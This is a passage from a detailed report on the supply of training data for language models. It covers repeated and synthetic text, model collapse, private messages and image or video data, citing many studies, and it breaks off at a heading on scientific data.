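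Pages also disappear on their own. Studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year. Some of those pages have only moved to a new address, but others are lost unless an archive such as Common Crawl saved them.

Developers are responding by collecting text that their competitors don't have. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that the leading models have felt so alike because companies trained them on substantially the same internet, and expects the models to diverge as companies build exclusive collections. If so, a single figure for the stock of text will mean less, because each company will have a different stock.

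### Text written by machines

Language models now add text to the web too, and nobody can reliably separate it from text written by people. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users upload 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year. By these figures, OpenAI's models were generating 9% to 25% as much text as all internet users, although most of it went to individual customers and never reached a public page.

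*Future of AI Models* (2025) reports that the texts used for training are becoming more alike and interprets this as an early sign of models learning from their own output. It calls its projection preliminary and the data noisy, so this is weak evidence of how much of the web is machine-written.

Contamination by AI-generated text mostly affects new pages. Text that people wrote before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is still available. If the indexed web has grown by at most 10% a year since then, at most a third of it is new, and a developer who discarded all the new text would run out about five months earlier than forecast.

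That assumes old pages stay online. If 16% of them vanish each year and new ones replace them, half of the indexed web is already newer than ChatGPT. Discarding that half would make the stock run out less than ten months sooner. Losing half of the stock to blocked sites and half of the remainder to contamination would make it run out about 19 months sooner, in early 2027 instead of late 2028. The growth rate affects the forecast more than any of these losses.

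They could still matter in another way, because old text contains nothing about recent events. If a developer stops at 2022 to keep the text clean, the model will lack information about the years since.

### Languages with little text

In some languages the text has already run out. *Arkios* (2026) describes a model for English and Nepali with about 1 billion parameters. Its developers gathered all the public Nepali text they could practically get, which came to 4.18 billion unique tokens, about one eight-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus. By the Chinchilla rule, that would be enough for a model with only 0.2 billion parameters. They trained on 150 billion tokens in total, repeating the Nepali text but going through most of the English web text less than once. They expect a larger model to improve much more in English than in Nepali, and consider new Nepali text the priority.

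Larger languages have more usable text, but less than the total for the web suggests. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. At that share, all other languages together have about 280 trillion tokens on the indexed web, of which perhaps 56 trillion are usable. If Chinese has 5% of the indexed web, it would have about 5 trillion usable tokens at the same discount for quality. That is a seventh of Qwen3's corpus, so a Chinese developer who wants a corpus of today's size would have to use a lot of code and text in other languages.

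These shares are uncertain. Another survey put English at only 20% of the web. If that is right, Common Crawl and Google are missing a lot of text in other languages, and the whole indexed web could be up to 2.25 times larger than estimated. There would be more Chinese and Hindi text to train on, though much of the missing text may be in places that crawlers can't reach.

Paying people to write new text makes sense for small amounts of specialised material, but not for a whole training corpus. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is close to the amount of usable text on the indexed web, but the wages would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

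### Why are AI companies buying old books?

In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that AI companies were buying used books in bulk through intermediaries. Toohey's *AI companies are buying up old books* (2026) reports that a book database called ISBNdb was offering AI companies printed books from before 2022, in orders of 1,000 to 1 million, as text that no model could have written. According to The News International's *AI companies quietly source printed books for model training* (2026), a company called 2077AI asked Pieter de Vries, a bookseller in Haarlem, for quotes on more than 3,000 books, with shipping to China, and he took the request for spam.

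IT之家's *AI公司被曝大量收购旧书，以获取“纯净”训练素材* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest summary of the 404 Media report. One bookseller, who used to sell about 20 books in a good week, had been selling hundreds since April. The buyers did not seem to care about subject, author or price, but nearly every book they ordered had an ISBN, the number that identifies a published book. IT之家 cautions that no firm evidence tied these purchases to ISBNdb or to a particular AI company. Three weeks later, Ryan, Summers and Yu interviewed the 404 Media reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, for *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (2026). Maiberg had traced one shipment of rare books to an Amazon AI training warehouse.

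Anthropic spent millions of dollars on printed books and had contractors scan them for training Claude. The cheapest way to scan a book is to cut off its spine and feed the loose pages through a fast scanner, which destroys the book. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *AI companies are destroying rare books*, objects that some of the books are hard to replace.

Copyright law gives companies a reason to buy the books they train on. A US court found that Anthropic's training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but the company had also kept a library of 7 million pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. A group of publishers has since sued Google, alleging that it trained Gemini on millions of copyrighted books without permission.

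Books add relatively little text. At one megabyte each, a million books contain about 250 billion tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus. It would take 132 million books to match that corpus, twice Lyman and Varian's estimate of how many titles exist.

The purchases make more sense as a response to a shortage of good text than as a response to a shortage of text overall. Microsoft had only 600 billion unique tokens of books and journals to train on, so a million new books would have increased that collection by about 40%. Trillions of tokens of free web text go unused, so companies that pay to buy, ship and scan books must think a page of a book is worth far more than a page of the web.

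## Can repeated or machine-written text replace new human text?

Repeated and machine-written text can each replace some new human text. A model learns almost as much from reading a text a second time as from reading new text of the same length, but each further pass adds less, and too many make the model worse. In experiments on small models, researchers have used extra computing power to get results that would otherwise require 2 to 13 times as much text. Machine-written text already makes up about half of some large corpora, and it works best when mixed with human text. It can make the contents of a corpus easier to learn, but it can't supply facts missing from both the corpus and the model that wrote the text.

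### How much is another pass worth?

Until about 2023, most large language models were trained on their corpus only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeating data hurts performance. They compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on a total of 178 billion tokens. The model trained on 44 billion tokens repeated four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the model trained without repetition.

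They then adapted the Chinchilla scaling law by replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For a few repetitions, *D*′ is close to *U*(1 + *R*), so repeated tokens count almost in full. For very many, the exponential term vanishes and *D*′ approaches 16*U*. The table works this out for a corpus of 1 trillion tokens:

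| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in new tokens (trillions) | Worth of the last pass (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

Training on the same text four times loses only 7% of the value that an equal amount of new text would have had. For a dataset of 1 trillion tokens, going from 16 passes to 100 means processing another 84 trillion tokens, but adds as much value as 5.5 trillion new ones. By the same formula, Microsoft lost about a tenth of the value by training MAI-Thinking-1 on its mathematics data 5.28 times.

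The estimate of the effective stock uses this law to account for repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to a corpus could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved no code.

### When does repetition do harm?

Under the 2023 formula, another pass over the training text never makes a model worse, but real models eventually overfit. They keep getting better at predicting their training text while getting worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, and their formula underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes.

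Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the familiar ones for the minimum possible loss, the loss added by a limited model, and the loss added by limited data. The last term grows with the number of repetitions and the number of parameters per unique token, because a big model has more capacity to memorize a small corpus.

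With 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, the best choice under the 2023 law was 7 passes with a model of 950 million parameters. Under a more detailed version of the new law, it was 3 passes with a model of 2.2 billion. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model predicted new text better, at 4.15 bits per token compared with 4.27 for the smaller one.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) didn't choose a formula in advance. They measured how much new text a model of the same size would need, in a single pass, to reach the same loss as a model trained on repeated text. For example, if four passes through 100 million tokens produce the same loss as one pass through 350 million, the 300 million repeated tokens are worth 250 million new ones, or 0.83 of a new token each.

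In their experiments, the tokens of a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new token. They also looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones on average, and found that it is roughly

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where *D*/*N* is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That gives five or six passes at the Chinchilla ratio of 20, and about ten at a ratio of 300.

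Model size hardly matters in this formula, although other researchers have reported that larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong explain that the effect of model size depends on whether the corpus grows with the model. On a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but the best number barely changed when the corpus grew in proportion to the model.

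The order of the repeats matters too. Going over one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.8 bits per token, a large increase that takes no extra compute to avoid.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, calculate that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should be trained with fewer passes. They also find that repeats lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find the reverse.

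Chai and Xiong attribute this disagreement to the method. Qin and colleagues calculated the value of a token from a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in that value. Direct measurement seems more reliable here. But Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters, and the largest in Chai and Xiong's main experiment had 361 million, so neither study shows what repetition does to a model with a trillion parameters.

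### What can extra computing power buy?

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed corpus with unlimited computing power. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text, about six millionths of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus, so that they could use computing power without regard for efficiency.

With the usual training settings, more passes over the text or more parameters soon led to overfitting. The main remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that the model keeps only what the text repeatedly reinforces. The best weight decay setting for the largest models tested was more than 30 times the standard one, and with it, results kept improving as models got bigger.

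Their other remedy was an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. One explanation for the benefit is that text usually offers several useful clues to what comes next, and each model tends to learn different ones. Running many models takes a lot of computation, but a single small model trained on the original text plus text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

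In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to get many models with less computation. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training adjustments and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned to imitate the previous copy's probabilities. Trained on 100 million tokens for 960 passes in total, the combined models matched a simple baseline trained on 12.9 times as much text. An ordinary ensemble had already matched a baseline with about 10 times as much text, so most of the gain did not depend on the new steps.

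Other research changes the training task. An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from those before it, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks. For each example, the training software hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the rest. A passage of *L* tokens has 2^*L* possible patterns of blanks but only about *L* beginnings from which to predict the next token, so a diffusion model gets a new pattern to fill in on nearly every pass.

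Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on corpora of 25 to 100 million tokens. When they fitted the 2023 formula to the diffusion models, *R*\* was about 500 instead of 15. At that value, 100 passes over a corpus help as much as one pass over new text 91 times its size, compared with 16 times for an ordinary model. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion.

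These comparisons may overstate the advantage of diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with similar noise and weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues gave both types of model the standard weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for repeated text. Ni and colleagues did try adding noise to ordinary models, and report that it narrowed the gap without closing it. Diffusion models can also take up to 16 times as much computing power as ordinary models to reach the same loss on text they read only once.

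| Method | Unique tokens | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 2.1 times |
| The same, ensemble of five models | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| The same, extrapolated to unlimited models of unlimited size | 200 million | 5.2 times |
| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 500 million | Over 3 times |
| Chain of saved copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | 12.9 times |

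Each row uses a different baseline, so the factor of 12.9 doesn't mean that Mandal and colleagues' method is more than twice as good as Kim and colleagues' best ensemble. Ordinary tuning also affects how many passes through the data are best. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), smaller batches and related changes raised the best stopping point for a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 20 passes to 32. Chai and Xiong, who kept the same training settings throughout, found that a model of about that size should stop after roughly four passes.

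Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the savings would persist with more text, though they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. Model size is the harder problem. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every unique token. At the same ratio, a model trained on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus would need 230 trillion parameters, about 140 times as many as DeepSeek used, and an ensemble would need several such models.

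The methods are more practical for scarce specialised text. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model given the usual training on the full 73 billion tokens.

### How much training text do machines already write?

Developers produce synthetic text mostly by asking a model to rewrite human documents. For Nemotron-3 Nano, for example, NVIDIA used five prompts to rewrite fairly good web pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. A model can also write from scratch when given a topic or a few source facts.

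NVIDIA's earlier public corpus, *Nemotron-CC* (2024), has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. The American company Arcee trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, on 17 trillion tokens, and reports that its dataset includes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of those are web text, and most of the rest are code or text in languages other than English. The French company Pleias trained a much smaller model, Baguettotron, with 321 million parameters, entirely on synthetic text that started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

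| Corpus | Tokens (trillions) | Synthetic (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 | None | 0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 1.9 | 30% |
| Trinity Large | 17 | Over 8 | About half |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | 10 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Baguettotron | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

The share for Trinity Large is approximate. Arcee used only part of a 20-trillion-token corpus, which DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, describes in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026). If the 8 trillion synthetic tokens belong to the full corpus, the share is closer to 40%.

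These figures show that developers find synthetic text useful, but they don't measure how much human text it can replace. Microsoft has not settled on one approach. It used synthetic text for more than half of Phi-4's training and for none of MAI-Thinking-1's.

### Is rewritten text better than the original?

A fair test must give both models the same human text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 164,000 web documents, again about 200 million tokens. One model with 300 million parameters trained only on these documents, with the number of passes and the weight decay carefully tuned. Another also trained on versions that Llama 3.1 8B had written by rewriting each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article.

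The researchers then tested both models on ordinary web pages. The rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41 nats per token, even though this test should have favoured the model trained only on such pages. Getting the same improvement from human text would have taken 1.48 times as many documents.

However, it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to replace one new human token. The 32 rewrites totaled about 3.7 billion tokens and were about as useful as 96 million new human tokens. By 32 rewrites, the benefit had also almost stopped growing.

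Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadocument" raised the saving from 1.48 to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into pieces and having Llama write reasoning to connect each piece to the next raised it to 1.80 times. These variants showed fewer signs of levelling off.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares many mixtures of synthetic and web text and finds that about 30% high-quality rewrites and 70% Common Crawl works best. For textbook-style text that a model writes itself, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller experiments. Models trained only on rewrites learned no faster than models trained only on web text, but models trained on a mixture with about one-third rewrites reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. This speedup saves computing power, but not necessarily human text.

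Synthetic text can also carry knowledge from one language into another. DatologyAI added machine translations of English documents to the training text of 3-billion-parameter models in other languages. Translations of random English pages helped only marginally, while translations of carefully chosen ones raised scores by 5%, so the quality of the original evidently matters.

Qin and colleagues doubt that rewriting helps large models at all. According to their fitted formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting a corpus without limit could help a model with 30 million parameters as much as adding new text up to 35 times the size of the corpus. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the equivalent is only 3% of the corpus's size. The benefit of repeating the corpus falls less steeply between the two models, from about 14 times its size to 1.5 times.

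Their rewriter had only 1.7 billion parameters, though, so a 7-billion-parameter model would be learning from a weaker one. Kim and colleagues, whose rewriter had 8 billion, found that more capable students gained more from synthetic text. Arcee used trillions of synthetic tokens for a far larger model, which also casts some doubt on Qin and colleagues' extrapolation, although Arcee was betting that the method would work and did not run a controlled test of it.

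### Model collapse

If models learn from text written by other models, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They further trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for those articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. After nine generations, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

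When models train on text written by earlier models, rare content tends to disappear first because it can be lost by chance. Suppose a fact appears once in a corpus, and each model writes a new corpus of the same length in which everything appears as often as before, on average. The chance that the fact is missing from the next corpus is about 37%, and if it is, later models can't learn it.

The losses accumulate, because a fact that survives one generation can disappear in the next:

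| Appearances in the human corpus | Chance of loss after 1 generation | Chance of loss after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.000003% |

This example assumes perfect copying. Real models also estimate probabilities imperfectly, and developers often set them to produce likely wording more often. Both can make rare content disappear sooner. The corpus becomes more uniform even though each sentence still looks normal.

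Keeping human text in the mixture removes most of the danger, because every generation then trains on the rare fact again. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the human text and all earlier output, and added each new generation's output to them.

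They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If new synthetic data replaces the old, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after one. If it accumulates, the error is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

times the error after one generation, however long the process continues. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors count for less.

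Training on a model's own output can even help. In 2025, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model clearly outperformed the first. This experiment covered only one generation, but Mandal and colleagues' chain of copies kept improving over dozens of cycles, each of which included human text.

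Collapse is therefore mainly a risk for a developer who discards human text or can no longer identify it. The evidence for safety comes from small models and at most a few dozen rounds of training, so large models could still slowly lose rare knowledge over many generations.

### Can synthetic text contain new information?

Information theory seems to rule it out. Let *W* stand for the facts about the world, *X* for a human corpus that records some of them, and *Y* for synthetic text that a computer makes from *X* alone. The data-processing inequality states that

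$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If no document mentions the depth of a certain lake, no amount of rewriting will reveal it. Random choices during the rewriting don't help either, since they have nothing to do with the lake.

The inequality often doesn't apply this neatly, because the rewriting model has knowledge from its own training. Llama 3.1 8B had trained on about 15 trillion tokens before it rewrote Kim and colleagues' 200 million, so some of the 1.48-fold saving may come from Llama's corpus. Their self-taught model is a cleaner case because teacher and student had only the same 200 million tokens, and the student still improved.

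This is possible because the inequality describes what a learner with unlimited computing power could extract. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to recover them, so under Shannon's theory, a page that lists the primes and their product is no more informative than a page with just the product. But the longer page is much more useful to anyone who can't factor the product.

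Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The first part, |*P*|, is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits still needed to encode the data using the program, similar to a language model's loss. Epiplexity is |*P*\*|, the length of the program with the smallest total. It measures the structure a learner can find in the data, while the second part measures what still looks random to the learner.

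Epiplexity is high when a long, elaborate program can predict the data better than a short one, as with natural text. A page of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity because no program can do better than guessing. A page that repeats one word also has almost none, because a very short program describes it.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simpler of their two methods takes the model's prediction error on each token at first reading, measured in bits, subtracts the trained model's error on the same token, and adds up the differences. If the error on each of a billion tokens falls from 4 bits to 3, the model has absorbed about a billion bits of structure. This method tends to give figures several times higher than the more rigorous one, but the two usually rank datasets in the same order.

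One of their experiments shows that computation can create something to learn. They started with random rows of 64 black or white cells and applied a fixed rule 48 times. Under the rule, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models then had to predict the final row from the first. The first row fully determines the final row, so the final row adds no information in Shannon's sense.

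The results depended on the rule. With rule 15, which makes simple repeating patterns, the models soon predicted the output perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, the output looked like noise and they learned nothing. With rule 54, which makes complicated but partly regular patterns, they kept improving with more computing power. All three datasets took the same amount of computation to make, so using computing power to make synthetic data doesn't guarantee that the data will be worth learning from.

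The same idea helps to explain several ways in which synthetic text can be useful:

- **Clearer presentation.** Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer questions about people only if they had read the same facts in varied wording. Rewriting supplies that variety without adding a single fact.
- **Richer answers.** Human text shows only the word that the writer chose. A teacher model also gives probabilities to the alternatives, so a student can learn that "sofa" would have fitted nearly as well as "chair". Mandal and colleagues cite this as one reason why their copies improve on each other.
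- **Checked answers.** If a model writes 100 different solutions to a problem and a program finds the one that works, the choice is worth up to 6.6 bits to a learner who couldn't have made it. Reinforcement learning from checked outcomes relies on this.

A check can also add information in Shannon's sense if it measures the real world, as a laboratory test does. The result then depends directly on *W* and not just on the old corpus, so the data-processing inequality does not apply.

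Developers may be able to select or generate text for its learnable structure. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a text generator that is rewarded when its output raises the epiplexity of another model's training data. Data with higher epiplexity led to better results on later tasks, both with and without further training. Finzi and colleagues caution that the measure does not account for whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so a model could learn a lot about the patterns of rule 54 without getting better at medicine.

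## What data beyond public text could models use?

Private messages and closed social networks may each hold about a quadrillion (10^15) tokens of text, roughly twice as much as the indexed web, but privacy rules, encryption and divided ownership keep most of it away from developers. The world's images and video are equivalent to perhaps 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens, though either figure could be ten times too high or too low. In a controlled experiment in 2026, pictures barely helped models predict text. Companies also spend billions of dollars a year paying people to create data, including tasks whose answers a computer can check. A pass or fail on such a task gives a model at most one bit of information, but that information may be about a skill that no text describes.

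### Private messages and closed platforms

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms from figures for a few large social networks. Facebook, for example, has about 3 billion users. The average user writes one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month, which comes to about 7 trillion tokens a year across all users. They rounded this up to 10 trillion, or 100 trillion over ten years. Facebook gets 3.6% of web traffic, so if every site had as much text relative to its traffic as Facebook, the total would be about 3,000 trillion tokens.

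| Platform | Text on the platform (trillion tokens) | Share of web traffic | Implied total (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 3.6% | 3,000 |
| Twitter | 17 | 1.3% | 1,370 |
| Instagram | 8 | 1.5% | 580 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.44% | 140 |
| Geometric mean | | | 760 |

The four totals differ by a factor of 20, so "about a quadrillion" is only an order of magnitude.

The paper's estimate for private messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020. Messages in a WhatsApp sample averaged 5.66 words, which the paper counts as 4.5 tokens. That gives 165 trillion tokens a year and a total of over a quadrillion. But a token is about 0.8 of a word, so 5.66 words should be about 7 tokens. The calculation seems to multiply by 0.8 instead of dividing. With the correction, people write about 260 trillion tokens a year on these apps, and four years of messages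 would total about a quadrillion.

Email could be an even larger source. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, most of them newsletters and advertisements. If a tenth are unique and have 50 words each, a year of email contains about 625 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues compare this one-year figure with the total on closed platforms, but a decade of email would contain several quadrillion tokens.

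Adding closed platforms and messages to the indexed web would bring the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens. This would postpone a shortage of training data by only about a year and a half, because training datasets were expected to grow so quickly.

### Why can't developers use private text?

Villalobos and colleagues say training on this text would be a grave violation of users' privacy, and they expect it to face legal challenges. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to process personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent, and restricts its reuse for new purposes. Consent is complicated for messages because one person in a conversation can't agree on behalf of the others.

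There are practical obstacles too. Meta doesn't have the text of WhatsApp messages to train on, because encryption lets only the people in a conversation read them. Competing companies own the rest, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. A model could also repeat private details to strangers. Morris and colleagues found that models tend to memorize unusual passages, and a message with somebody's address or diagnosis is unusual in this way.

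Private text that belongs to a business is easier to get, because a developer can buy a licence. OpenAI has made agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). But a company's internal documents may be part of its advantage over competitors. One reader's reply to willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* predicts that most large companies will insist that AI developers keep none of their data, and will change suppliers if they suspect a developer is keeping it.

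### How many tokens is a picture worth?

Adding pictures to a count of text tokens requires converting images into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite one estimate that an image has at least as much information as three tokens of text. Image models often use hundreds of tokens per image, but many of those are probably redundant. The researchers took the geometric mean of the low and high figures, which is about 30 tokens per image. If people take a trillion photographs a year, ten years of photographs are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens.

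For video, they started with YouTube, where people upload over 500 hours every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year. YouTube has 7% of web traffic, so ten years of uploads at that rate imply about 135 trillion seconds of video on the whole web. They say they counted each second as one image, worth 30 tokens. That would make about 4,050 trillion tokens, but their published total is 1,350 trillion, which fits 10 tokens per second.

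Epoch AI's later estimate includes far less video. It counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet, and treats each image or second as equivalent to 22 text tokens. That figure comes from an unusually compact encoder that describes an image with 32 codes. Each code carries fewer bits than a text token because it comes from a smaller vocabulary. Images and video together add about 400 trillion tokens, roughly as much as the effective stock of public text.

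The table shows how the totals change with the exchange rate. The values in the images column would also apply to Epoch AI's 10 trillion seconds of video.

| Tokens per image or second | Source of the rate | 10 trillion images (trillion tokens) | 135 trillion seconds of video (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lower limit for an image | 30 | 405 |
| 10 | Implied by the published video total | 100 | 1,350 |
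| 22 | Compact encoder | 220 | 2,970 |
| 30 | Villalobos and colleagues' midpoint | 300 | 4,050 |
| 1,024 | Chameleon-34B, a model from Meta | 10,240 | 138,000 |

The choice of encoder alone changes the total more than 300-fold. A developer who switches from 22 tokens per image to 1,024 gets 47 times as many tokens from the same pictures.

This is one reason Epoch AI's range for all the data available by 2030 is so wide, from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens. To illustrate the top of the range, Epoch AI adds 2 quadrillion tokens of text to 4 quadrillion tokens of images and video, at 100 tokens each. It then assumes that the total doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80%, and that developers train on the rest ten times. This gives 24 quadrillion, which Epoch AI rounds down to 20 quadrillion.

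Counting only the speech in videos avoids having to convert footage into an equivalent amount of text. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or 2 to 3 tokens a second. If somebody were talking throughout ten years of YouTube uploads, the transcripts would come to about 20 to 30 trillion tokens, slightly less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus. Transcripts of public audio recordings would add 1 to 3 trillion. Epoch AI's figure for audio is 50 to 100 trillion tokens because it counts the sound itself, not just the words.

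Unlike text, video is also easy to produce in huge quantities. Factories made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce 2 × 10^17 seconds of video, over 1,000 times the larger estimate of the video on the web now, though most of it would contain little useful information because the cameras would be in pockets.

### Do images and video improve a model's language?

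These token equivalents would relieve a shortage of text only if models could learn from pictures what they now learn from text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names multimodal and synthetic data as the two main reasons developers are unlikely to run out of data. Experiments from 2026 suggest that pictures are a poor substitute for text, at least in small models.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with another 520 billion tokens of other media. The model also trained on video predicted web text about as well as the text-only model, or very slightly better. On a different collection of text, every model trained with other media did slightly worse than the text-only model. According to the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, an extra 520 billion tokens of text would have reduced the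 part of the loss due to limited data by about a fifth.

Training on captioned images made models slightly worse at predicting web text. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions are the cause, because they are unlike ordinary web pages. Text helped with images much more than the reverse. For a fixed amount of visual data, adding text consistently improved the images that a model generated.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models with up to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, which included images and the text around them. Adding the multimodal tokens hardly changed average scores on 16 text tests. With all 75 billion, reaching the same loss on plain text took 16.9% more computing power than with text alone.

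The multimodal data made the corpus 30% larger, so if training on it had not helped the models with plain text, they should have needed 30% more computing power to match the text-only loss. They needed less than that, and by this measure the multimodal data replaced about a tenth of the computation on text.

In *More Than Seeing*, the same team (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pictures were responsible for the saving in the earlier study. They trained pairs of models on identical text, but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. If pictures taught the models much about language, the models with blanks should have been worse at predicting plain text. The two groups' losses differed by 0.006% on average, so the saving probably came from the words around the pictures.

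Training on the pictures improved the models' performance on some spatial problems described entirely in words, such as finding a route or keeping track of where objects are. The gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent. These results only partly support LeCun's argument that watching the world teaches physics.

Results are also mixed when developers add vision to a finished language model, which is the more common method. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a model that learned to look up items in a text by their position and failed when the test differed from its training. Further training on an image version of the task nearly doubled its success on the unfamiliar text versions. But *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that adding vision to two families of language models gave essentially no benefit on a problem stated in text, although the same models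 did much better when the problem was shown as a picture. Further training on matched text and image versions substantially improved the text results, so models may be able to use some of what they learn from pictures only after such training.

### Scientific data

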